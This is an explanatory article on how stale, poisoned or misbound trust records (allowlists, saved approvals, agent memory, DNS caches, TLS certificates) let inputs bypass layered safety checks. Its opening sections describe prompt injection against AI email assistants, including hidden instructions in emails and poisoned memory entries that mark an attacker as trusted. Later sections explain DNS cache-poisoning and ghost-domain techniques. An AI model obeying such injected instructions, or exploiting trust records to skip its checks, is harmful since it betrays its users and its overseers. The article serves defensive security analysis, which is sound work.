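# How stale or poisoned trust records defeat layered safety checks in AI agent pipelines

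## What trust records are and how one can switch off several checks

A trust record is stored information that lets a later input or action pass with less checking than a new one would get. Examples include allowlists, which name the domains, commands or tools that software lets through without further checks, and standing approvals, which are permissions that a user gave once and that the software saves and reuses. Reputation scores for senders and caches of earlier answers are also trust records. AI agents (language models that act through software tools) can rely on any of these, and some add a long-term memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists memory and tool authorization among the design choices that can contain or amplify an agent's vulnerabilities.

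The trouble with such records is easy to state. When one is wrong, the checks that might have exposed the error do not run.

### The checks around an email assistant

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI models, tools and checks in which models take actions for a user. One example is an assistant that summarises a user's inbox and can send replies. One piece of software fetches the mail, a model reads it and drafts an answer, and another tool sends the answer, with safeguards between these steps.

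Designers of such a pipeline worry most about prompt injection, in which an AI reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from its user. An email can carry these instructions in text that no human reader would notice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion used to fool people, so a filter has no fixed phrase to search for. OpenAI has also said that some of these attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

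Developers use layered checks, which are multiple safeguards meant to catch what the others miss. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the checks around its Gemini assistant, four of which serve as the example here. First, an input filter scans emails and files for malicious instructions and discards what it flags. Second, training on adversarial examples makes the model less likely to obey any instructions the filter misses. Third, Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Fourth, an outbound filter removes suspicious links from the answer and blocks external images from loading, because a web address can carry private data out.

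Suppose the user once ticked "always trust this supplier". Depending on how the developers used that setting, it may exempt the supplier's messages from the input filter, replies to the supplier from user approval, and the supplier's links from the outbound filter. That would leave only the model's training as a check, and even that may weaken if the software passes the word "trusted" to the model with the message.

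### Five parts, and three ways to fail

Five things describe any trust record:

- its binding, meaning what it is attached to: a name, a folder, a domain, or the exact content approved
- what it asserts
- who may write it
- its scope, the actions, places, users and tasks it covers
- its lifetime, how long it counts before it must be renewed; withdrawing it earlier is revocation

In the example, the binding is the supplier's email address. The scope is every message and reply, and the lifetime is unlimited because nobody set an end date. The assertion is less clear, because the user may have meant only "I know this firm", while the software treats the tick as "nothing from this address can do harm".

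This is common with approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They warn against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of being asked. Even a considered answer has limits, because a permission set in advance may not fit a later context, as found in earlier research cited by *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

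A stale record was correct when someone made it but no longer fits the facts, for example because the supplier's bookkeeper has left and the address has passed to somebody else. A poisoned record was false from the start because an attacker created or altered it. For example, a hidden instruction in an email can get the assistant to save a note that a stranger is a trusted supplier. In the third kind of failure, the record is true and current but tied to the wrong thing. The supplier is honest and still owns the address, but the address does not determine what a given message contains, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's mailbox inherits the exemption.

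*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a real message of this sort, analysed by the security firm Barracuda. It paired an ordinary phishing lure for the human reader with hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The message came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. The domain may well have deserved its good reputation, but that reputation was no evidence about the text of the email.

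The three failures need different repairs. A shorter lifetime limits the harm from a stale record, and control over who may write limits poisoning, but a record bound to the wrong thing can fail even when it is new and under its rightful owner's control. In practice, the failures also overlap. A record attached to a name doesn't show when it has gone stale, because the name stays the same when the thing behind it changes. This matters for tool servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP) and for saved approvals in coding tools such as Cursor.

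### Why systems keep them

Agent pipelines skip some checks partly to save time and cost. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, blocks proposed actions it judges dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three kinds of action that never reach the classifier: uses of built-in allowlisted tools that cannot change anything, such as file search; actions covered by the user's always-allow rules; and edits inside the project folder. Routine coding therefore avoids the delay of a classifier call, and the user can still review the edits through version control.

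Interruptions probably matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports about agents and users' files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some of these users had turned off every prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Prompts that frequent also stop being much of a check. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap between the testers and the classifier should be treated with some caution, because the testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of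 their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for its own product.

Prompt fatigue is a fair argument for remembering a user's answers. If the fiftieth prompt stops only one dangerous command in twenty, replacing it with a saved "yes" loses little. The larger loss comes when the saved answer also covers commands the user was never asked about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that *always allow* options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can do almost anything.

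Many people wrote those rules when the only check they would skip was the prompt on their screen. Auto mode then replaced the prompt with a classifier, and the old rules would have exempted commands from that check too, though the users had never considered it. Anthropic's engineers noticed this and made auto mode set aside the broadest rules, but they acknowledge that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

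### What one record does to the miss rate

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) justifies layered checks by multiplying probabilities. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of each layer's probability of missing it. In an invented example, three independent detectors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

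Now let 5% of the harmful inputs match a trust record that skips all three detectors. Those inputs all get through, and the remaining 95% face the detectors as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The miss rate is now about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher than before. Out of 100,000 harmful inputs, 5,095 get through, up from 100, and 5,000 of them use the record.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves a general version. Suppose some shared event that can disable all the layers has probability at most γ, and that outside this event the layers err independently with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then the chance that every layer misses is at most

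γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

The formula is an upper bound because it assumes that every layer fails whenever the shared event happens. With a record that skips every layer, they all do fail. As the product shrinks towards zero, the total falls towards γ, so better detectors soon make little difference. In the example, adding a fourth detector lowers the rate from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving the share of harmful inputs that match the record lowers it to 2.6%. Leaving just one of the three detectors on for matching inputs lowers it to about 0.6% (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001).

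The 0.1% figure assumes that the checks fail independently. Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. The conditions favored the checks because no attacker was adapting to them. A layer of fixed text rules missed 13.4% of the actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together by the same calculation, but they missed 5.2%. Three detectors built on similar models would therefore be unlikely to reach 0.1%, and the invented record would raise their miss rate by less than fiftyfold. Starting from Yang's 5.2%, it would roughly double the rate, to 9.9%, because a bad record causes a smaller proportional increase when the checks already miss more.

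The 5% is the less reliable of the two numbers because it assumes that harmful inputs match the trust record only by chance. An attacker who learns which address or domain a system exempts will send everything through it, raising the share towards 100%.

Safety engineers call this general problem a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines these as events in which several failures arise from one shared cause and so defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry led the work on them, with a first guideline in 1975. A failure caused by a trust record is harder to find than a textbook case such as a flood that leaves three pumps broken, because all three detectors still work after the attack gets through. A test of each would again show a miss rate of 10%.

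### Remembered checks and the time between

Computer scientists were wary of remembered permissions well before there were AI agents. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew up five design principles in 1974 from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and that he and Michael Schroeder expanded the work into a tutorial a year later. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out eight principles, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw that designers would want to save time by remembering the result of a check, and asked that such proposals "be examined skeptically". If someone's authority changes, the system must update the remembered results too. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so designers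 may still cache results if they can justify it.

The same paper shows why it matters who may write a record. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara is on the list of permitted readers, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. These questions also apply to agents, because their permissions are often stored in ordinary files that they can edit. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with AI agents. The platform lets agents edit files in the user's project folders freely but always asks before a write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The stated reason is that an unprompted write to an agent's configuration could change the agent's permissions.

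Any remembered check also creates a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a period between checking something and acting on it when it can change. The term comes from older work on operating systems, where an attacker might swap a file just after a program had verified it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this gap in agents that handle email, calendars, bank accounts and travel bookings. They judged that 56 of 66 ordinary multi-step tasks could contain it, for example when one step reads a calendar and a later step relies on the calendar being unchanged. The gap averaged 1.7 seconds in the chat environment where they timed it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports follow-on work that found the gap in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click. With a trust record,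 the gap can last for years because it starts on the day somebody gave approval.

Sometimes a check cannot run because a filter times out or no human is there to approve. A system fails open if it then lets the input or action through, and fails closed if it blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode stops and hands over to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, it fails closed by ending the process. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred designs that refuse by default because people soon notice a mistaken refusal, whereas mistaken access may go unnoticed in normal use. An overly permissive trust record can go unnoticed for the same reason, since users don't complain about a prompt that never appears.

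## DNS caches: forged answers and deleted names that still resolve

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a machine's numerical address, and it has relied on cached answers since the 1980s. Most other internet services depend on DNS, as do the checks around AI agents. An allowlist may name a trusted domain, but DNS determines which machine receives the traffic.

### How a resolver remembers

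A computer that needs the address of www.example.com usually asks a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many users. A resolver with nothing stored first queries a root server, at the top of the naming tree, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those servers refer it to the name server for example.com, which supplies the address. The referral from .com is a delegation, a record of which server has authority over example.com.

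The resolver caches the address and the referrals, so it can skip some or all of these steps for the next user. Each cached item has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds the resolver may keep it before asking again. A domain's owner sets the TTL on the domain's own records, and the operator of the parent zone, such as .com, sets the TTL on the delegation.

A cached DNS answer is a trust record bound to a name. It lasts for its time to live (TTL) and applies to everyone who uses the resolver that cached it, so one bad entry can misdirect all the customers of an internet provider.

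### Forged answers

A resolver generally accepts the first reply that matches its query. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) lists four conditions for a match. The reply must repeat the question, carry the query's ID number, appear to come from the server that the resolver asked, and arrive at the port (a numbered channel on the machine) that the query was sent from.

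In 2008 only the query ID gave much protection against forged answers. An attacker could often choose the question by sending it to the resolver. Faking the sender's address was easy because many networks did not filter out packets with false addresses. Many resolvers also used the same port for every query. The ID is a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values, and an attacker who cannot see the query has only about a tenth of a second to guess the ID before the real answer arrives.

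Suppose the attacker gets 100 forged replies, each with a different ID, to the resolver before the real one arrives. The chance that one of them matches the query's ID is 100 in 65,536, or about 1 in 655. If none matches, the resolver caches the real answer and sends no new query for that name until the TTL runs out. With a TTL of one day, 500 attempts would take 500 days.

That wait looked like a defence, and an early draft of Hubert and van Mook's document treated a long TTL as a source of security. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky disagreed. In *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008), he recalls telling a conference the year before that "TTL's are not a security feature".

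Kaminsky then found a way around the wait. A TTL prevents repeat queries only for names already in the cache, so an attacker can ask for 1.example.com, then 2.example.com and so on, starting a new race with each name.

With one lucky guess, an attacker could win the race for 83.example.com, a name nobody uses, and replace the cached records for all of example.com. This worked because a DNS reply can also contain a referral, and resolvers accepted extra records as long as they belonged to the same domain.

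The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − F / (I × P))^A

where F is the number of forged replies per race, I the number of possible IDs, P the number of possible ports and A the number of races. (Hubert and van Mook also divide by the number of name servers the domain has, since the attacker must guess which one the resolver asked.) With 100 replies per race, one known port and 500 races:

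1 − (1 − 100 / 65,536)^500 ≈ 0.53

The 500 races take less than a minute at a tenth of a second each. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that Kaminsky poisoned a cache in under ten seconds in testing.

In Hubert and van Mook's full formula, the number of races is the time available divided by the TTL, which is why a longer TTL seemed to help. Changing the name each time takes the TTL out of the calculation. Their figures for an attacker who sends 7,000 forged replies a second show how much difference this makes:

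| Attack | Time to reach a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| Same name each time, TTL of one hour | about a week |
| Same name each time, TTL of one minute | under 3 hours |
| New name each time, one known port | 7 seconds |
| New name each time, 64,000 possible ports | about 116 hours |

The time to live (TTL) limited how often an attacker could try to forge a given name, but the attacker could succeed with any name under the domain. The attacker also chose the forged record's TTL, so the TTL, which was supposed to protect the cache, could keep the false entry in place.

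The last row of the table shows the effect of the repair. On 8 July 2008 most makers of DNS software released patches together, before the details were public. By 23 July the details had leaked and working attack code was in circulation, according to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. The patches made resolvers pick a random port for each query, which adds roughly 16 bits to what an attacker must guess. In the worked example, with 64,000 ports:

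1 − (1 − 100 / (65,536 × 64,000))^500 ≈ 0.000012

That is about 0.001%, down from 53%. Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability* recounts that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already built random ports into a DNS program in 2000 as a precaution against this whole class of attack.

Random ports make forgery much harder but not impossible, as CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warned. Edge reports that a Linux developer, Evgeniy Polyakov, poisoned a patched resolver in under ten hours over a fast local network. The patched resolver still checked whether a reply contained the right numbers, but could not verify who had written the rest.

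A poisoned entry could also undermine the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, which ought to expose a machine at the wrong address. Hubert and van Mook point out that some certificate issuers checked that an applicant controlled a domain only by sending an email to it, and email delivery generally relies on DNS. An attacker who poisoned the issuer's resolver could receive that email and obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's domain, so the certificate check was not independent of the DNS record.

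### Deleted names

*Ghost Domain Names* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2012) described a failure that, unlike cache poisoning, needs no forged reply. When investigators find that a domain serves phishing pages or controls hijacked computers, they can have the registry delete its delegation from the parent zone. Resolvers receive no notice of the deletion and keep using their cached copies until the TTL runs out, which should delay the takedown by a day or two at most.

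However, most resolvers also accepted changes to a delegation from the domain's own name server. While the cached copy lasted, a resolver kept sending queries to the attacker's server, and the replies could include a new name-server record with a full TTL. The resolver ranked this record as highly as the one it already held, so it replaced the old record and restarted the countdown. An attacker who repeated this before each expiry could keep a deleted domain working for a very long time, using only messages that followed the DNS rules.

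In August 2011, Jiang and colleagues tested 19,045 open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone, to find out how common the weakness was. They created ten subdomains of a test domain, had every resolver cache the delegations, and deleted the subdomains four hours later. For a week they kept refreshing nine of the deleted names, using various TTLs and refresh intervals, and left the tenth alone for comparison. They probed every resolver every ten minutes.

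More than 93% of the resolvers still gave an address for a refreshed name after its original TTL had expired, and more than 70% did so a week later. The drop is not evidence that resolvers detected the refreshing, because over 85% of those that lost the name were either clusters of caches behind one address or machines that tended to lose cached entries anyway. About 10% of resolvers also kept resolving the comparison name, because they ran very old software that let ordinary queries renew it.

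Open resolvers may be less well maintained than those that serve only a company's staff or a provider's customers, so the 93% may be too high for resolvers in general. But the latest version of BIND, the leading DNS server program, also had the weakness, as did eight of the ten well-known public DNS servers tested. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that criminals had used it.

They considered three repairs:

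- accept a delegation only from the parent zone
- refuse to overwrite a cached record with one of equal rank
- accept the new name-server record but keep the old expiry time

They preferred the first because the parent has authority over a delegation. Under either option, an honest owner who moves to a new name server must wait for the cached delegations to expire. Among the million most popular domains, 78% had delegations with a TTL of two days.

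Kaminsky had objected to a similar rule in 2008, a proposed one-character patch that would lock a name-server record in the cache for its full TTL. The patch would probably have stopped ghost domains too, but a change to Google's name servers would then have taken 95 hours to reach everyone. Kaminsky argued that no operator would install a patch that could cause such an outage.

Keeping the old expiry time avoids that delay. Jiang and colleagues considered it a stopgap, but it became the usual fix, and for ten years people generally believed the problem was solved. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Ghost Domain Reloaded* (2023), then found two new ways to keep a deleted domain alive. One uses a time-of-check to time-of-use gap in how some resolver programs check whether a delegation has expired. The other uses a series of ever deeper subdomains, each with its own new delegation, and can keep a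 domain alive for 127 times the TTL, or about four months if the TTL is one day.

All 41 public DNS services in the study, including Google's and Cloudflare's, were vulnerable to at least one of the methods. In a test of 210,000 resolvers, more than 25% still resolved a deleted name one month after it was deleted and its cached record had expired. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the DNS standards, which do not require a resolver to check the parent zone for current information. Revoking a name therefore depends on old cached copies expiring, and an attacker can interfere with that.

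### The flaws of October 2025

Predictable numbers and overly permissive caching were problems again on 22 October 2025, when the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND, disclosed two flaws that could let forged answers into BIND's cache. According to ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025), a weak random number generator could in some circumstances let an attacker predict both the port and the query ID. The 0.001% in the worked example assumes that neither is predictable. An attacker who can predict both doesn't need thousands of guesses.

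The second flaw involved records that the resolver had never requested. ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) describes BIND as too lenient about which records it accepted from an answer. SecurityWeek's *BIND Updates Address High-Severity Cache Poisoning Flaws* rates both flaws 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Code demonstrating the second flaw was public a week after the announcement, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ISC BIND security advisory (AV25-693)* (2025).

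NLnet Labs released a fix for a related flaw in Unbound, another widely used resolver, on the same day, and a second fix on 26 November because the first was incomplete. NLnet Labs' *CVE-2025-11411* (2025) explains that a forged reply could include unsolicited name-server records, which Unbound ranked highly enough to replace the delegation in its cache. Ghost domains had relied on much the same overwriting, but with a record sent by the domain's real operator. Haixin Duan, who worked on both ghost-domain studies, was among the researchers credited with finding the Unbound flaw.

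### What signatures add

The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a resolver check who wrote a record. A domain's operator signs its records with a private key, and the parent zone publishes a signed fingerprint of the matching public key in a DS record. The same arrangement links each zone to the one above it, up to the root, whose public key the resolver already holds. A forged reply fails even if it has the right ID and port, because the forger cannot produce the signature.

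Few lookups get this protection. In 2025, 36% of users had resolvers that check signatures, and 7% of domains were signed and linked to their parent zone, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The first figure uses the definition of validation in APNIC's *How we measure* (2023). CircleID, an internet industry site, observes that this figure largely reflects choices by internet providers and that only the second reflects choices by domain operators.

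A forged answer fails only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If these conditions were independent, both would hold for about 2.5% of user–domain pairs (0.36 × 0.07). The share of actual lookups could be quite different, since people visit some domains far more than others.

DNSSEC signatures protect less against stale records than against forged ones. Jiang and colleagues expected a fully deployed DNSSEC to defeat ghost domains, because a DS record can come only from the parent zone and the attacker cannot renew it. Once that record expires, a resolver can no longer authenticate the deleted domain. But it may still resolve the name as unsigned, and refusing every unsigned answer is impractical while 93% of domains lack a secure delegation.

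Resolvers also cache DS records, so a correction takes time to spread. New guidelines described by APNIC recommend setting a TTL of 5 to 15 minutes whenever a DS record changes and restoring the normal value a few days later. The short TTL lets operators undo a mistake quickly. For ordinary records on a resolver without random ports, however, a short TTL gives a forger more chances to get a false answer in before the real one for the same name.

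A signature also cannot show that a domain still belongs to the organisation that people originally trusted. If a registration lapses and a stranger buys the name, the stranger can sign its records correctly. DNS then gives the right answer, and the stale record is elsewhere. In the case of Salesforce's Agentforce, the stale record was an allowlist entry for an expired domain.

DNSSEC also has a long-lived trust record, the copy of the root key stored in every resolver that checks signatures. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the root, planned the first replacement of this key for 2017 but waited until October 2018 because many operators had not updated their systems, as ICANN recalled in July 2026. A resolver that holds only the old key fails closed because it cannot verify anything signed under the new one, whereas a stale delegation fails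 open because the deleted name keeps working.

The root has no parent zone that could confirm a new key, so the current key signs its successor. Many resolvers accept the new key automatically after seeing it in the root zone for a set period, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. ICANN replaced the root key for the second time on 11 October 2026, 21 months after the new key first appeared in the root zone. ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, though some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

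## Web certificates: revocation that browsers often ignored

A website's certificate can expose a forged DNS answer, but it is also a trust record and can remain valid for months after the facts behind it change. DNS has no way to recall a cached answer, but certificate issuers can revoke a certificate before it expires. For years, revocation did little good because many browsers either never checked for it or accepted the certificate anyway when they couldn't complete the check.

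### What a certificate asserts

A website that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, has a pair of keys. Its server keeps the private key secret, and a certificate links the public key to a domain name such as example.com. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust, signs the certificate. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date before it accepts the connection.

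For most certificates, the applicant proves control of a domain by placing a random number from the certificate authority (CA) in the domain's DNS records or on its website. The CA doesn't check whether the applicant is honest. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry et al., 2023) describes a certificate as a cache of this domain check. At the time of the study, browsers could rely on a certificate for up to 398 days, whereas cached DNS records usually last for hours or days.

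The evidence behind a certificate could also be older than the certificate. A CA could check that a customer controlled a domain, then issue certificates for it for 398 days without checking again. In the worst case, a certificate could expire 796 days after the CA's last check.

### How a certificate becomes false

A certificate binds a domain name to a key, and either can end up in the wrong hands. A thief who copies the private key can run a server that passes for the real site. In 2021 a breach at the hosting company GoDaddy exposed the private keys of some customers. The breach accounted for over 65% of the revocations for stolen keys that Ma and colleagues later counted.

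A domain can also change owners while the previous owner still holds a valid certificate and its key. An attacker can do this cheaply by registering an attractive name, obtaining a certificate and returning the name for a refund. The next owner has no reason to suspect that someone else can still impersonate the site.

Changing hosting companies has a similar effect. Many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that serves their pages from machines around the world. The CDN often obtains the certificate and keeps the private key itself. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that the CDN may still hold working credentials after the customer has left.

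In those cases the certificate is a stale record. A CA can also issue a certificate to the wrong applicant, through its own error or because an attacker has poisoned its DNS cache. Such a certificate is wrong from the start, and it is a poisoned record if an attacker caused the mistake.

To use any of these certificates against a site's visitors, an attacker must also intercept their connections, for instance by controlling a wireless network or poisoning a resolver's cache. The browser would normally reject the impostor, but it accepts one that has a valid certificate and its key.

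### Lists, live checks and staples

The oldest method of revocation is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. To check even one certificate, a browser has to download the whole list, which it keeps until it expires. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that this could be a heavy burden. The list for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, the largest was 76 megabytes, and most lists expired within a day.

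The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a short query. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange is usually smaller than a kilobyte, and the browser can cache the answer for a few days. But the browser has to wait for the reply on the first visit to a site, and the CA learns which site the user is visiting.

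Stapling removes most of the delay and the loss of privacy, because the website's own server periodically fetches the signed answer and attaches it to each new connection. This works well for an honest site, but an impostor with a stolen key can leave the staple out. In March 2015, only about 3% of certificates were served only by servers that supported stapling, so a browser could hardly treat a missing staple as a warning.

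Must-staple was meant to close that gap. It is a mark in the certificate that requires browsers to reject any connection without a fresh staple. An impostor could still present a "good" answer obtained before the revocation, but only until that answer expired. Few sites asked for the mark, and Firefox was the only major browser to enforce it.

### Why a live check that fails open adds little

Suppose an attacker has stolen a site's key and controls the wireless network in a café. The CA has already revoked the site's certificate because of the theft. When a customer opens the site, the attacker's server presents the revoked certificate, and the browser sends an OCSP query to the CA. The query passes through the attacker's network, so the attacker discards it. If the browser fails open when no answer arrives, it accepts the certificate.

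Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that such checks are "like a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He added that a check could work 99% of the time and still be worthless. The 99% are ordinary connections, where nobody is trying to block the check. An attacker in the café can make it fail every time, so it doesn't count as an independent layer.

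Downloaded lists have a partial advantage here. In ImperialViolet (2014), Langley describes a critic's argument that a browser might fetch a list over a safe connection at home and still have it in the café. This helps only if the browser already holds the right CA's list, the list includes the revocation, and the copy has not expired. Most lists last less than a day, so a traveller would often be unprotected.

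A browser could avoid the problem by failing closed, but browser makers had reasons not to, including the risk of outages. If a CA's status server went down, every site with a certificate from that CA would become unreachable, and users might well blame the browser. The status servers would also become attractive targets for anyone who wanted to take many sites offline at once.

Delay was another concern. Langley put the median time for a successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. The checks also raised privacy concerns, because a CA that receives a query learns the user's network address and which site they are visiting. OCSP queries usually travel unencrypted, so anyone else who can watch the traffic learns the same things.

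Liu and colleagues thought browsers should fail closed anyway. They argued that CAs could distribute their revocation lists and responses through a CDN, and that customers whose sites broke would press unreliable CAs to improve. These are good answers to the worry about outages, but they don't protect the privacy of a user whose browser has to send a query.

Google instead used CRLSets, a short list of revocations that it compiles and sends to Chrome in advance. Langley had hoped that CAs would separate urgent revocations from routine ones so that Google could send only the urgent ones, but by 2014 most had not.

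### What researchers found between 2014 and 2023

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many web servers, disclosed a bug known as Heartbleed. It let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, without leaving a record on the server. That memory could include the server's private key, so a careful operator had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

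In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues measured how many did. They used 28 scans of the internet, roughly one a week from October 2013 to April 2014, and kept the valid certificates for the million most popular domains. They then tested the servers for features that only a vulnerable or formerly vulnerable version of OpenSSL was likely to have. On servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable, this method was right 98.1% of the time.

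They found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. Three weeks after the announcement, operators had not replaced 73% of them and had not revoked 87%. Ignorance of the bug can't explain most of these failures, because only about 10% of the vulnerable sites were still running the faulty software. Even when operators replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases. And 4.1% of the replacements reused the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could use the new certificate too.

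The CAs' publishing schedules did not cause the problem either, since 95% of their revocation lists were less than a day old. Revocations dropped at weekends, which suggests that they depended on staff being at work. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

Liu and colleagues studied the web more broadly, using 74 scans from October 2013 to March 2015 and about five million valid certificates. By the end of that period, over 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, up from about 1% before Heartbleed. To test how browsers handled revocation, the team built 244 sites, each with its own certificate chain, and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The sites varied in which certificate was revoked, how the revocation was announced and whether the revocation information was available.

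By default, no browser both checked every certificate properly for revocation and refused to connect when it could not get an answer. Internet Explorer came closest. Chrome on Apple computers made no live checks for ordinary certificates, and the mobile browsers tested made no checks at all. Several browsers also treated an "unknown" answer as "good".

Chrome's list contained 41,105 of the 11.46 million revocations the team collected, or 0.35%. That percentage exaggerates the list's weakness, because Google intended it to cover only important cases. But even for the thousand most popular domains, where one would expect better coverage, the list contained only 41 of the 392 revocations.

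Ma and colleagues studied certificates that should have been revoked. They took five billion certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that CAs issue, and compared them with revocation lists, registration dates for .com and .net domains, and three months of daily DNS scans in 2022. For example, if a domain's registration date was later than a certificate's start date, a former owner might still hold a working key.

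| Event | Domains newly affected per day | Median time the certificate stayed valid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtained the private key | 347 | 398 days |
| The domain had a new registration | 1,214 | 90 days |
| The site left Cloudflare, a large CDN | 7,722 | 300 days |

Most of these counts are probably too low, because registration dates don't change when one owner sells a domain directly to another, and Cloudflare was only one of many companies that held keys for their customers. Not every case is dangerous, and there is no suggestion that Cloudflare misused its former customers' keys. The study had no data on actual attacks, but it found that about 1% of a random sample of 100,000 re-registered domains had links to malware or malicious pages while the previous owner held a stale certificate.

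The pattern persisted into 2026. Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. At any one time, about 2.7% of the valid certificates belonged to registrations that had already ended. The rate for the whole web is likely lower, because new domains tend to be short-lived.

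Of 675,000 such certificates that had expired, CAs had revoked 4.3%. The typical certificate outlived its domain registration by 75 days, close to the 90-day lifetime most of them had. When CAs did revoke a certificate, the median reduction in the stale period was 92%. About 40% of the domains had disappeared within five days of registration, which would be consistent with attackers buying names, obtaining certificates and asking for refunds. That figure is an upper limit on such abuse of refunds, since registrars also delete names quickly when they detect other abuse.

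### Sending every revocation to the browser

Since version 137, released in April 2025, Firefox on desktop has checked revocations with a system called CRLite. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the browser downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates in the transparency logs, updates it every 12 hours, and consults it on the user's computer. The attacker in the café can no longer defeat the check by discarding a query, because the browser doesn't send one. The attacker would have to stop the browser from receiving updates before the visit.

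The difficulty was the size of the CAs' full lists, which come to about 300 megabytes. CRLite stores them in filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A basic filter never misses a revoked certificate but wrongly flags some good ones. Mozilla knows from the transparency logs which good certificates exist, so it can find these errors in advance and correct them with a second filter. The average user downloads 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list was twice that size and covered about 1% of revocations, by Mozilla's count.

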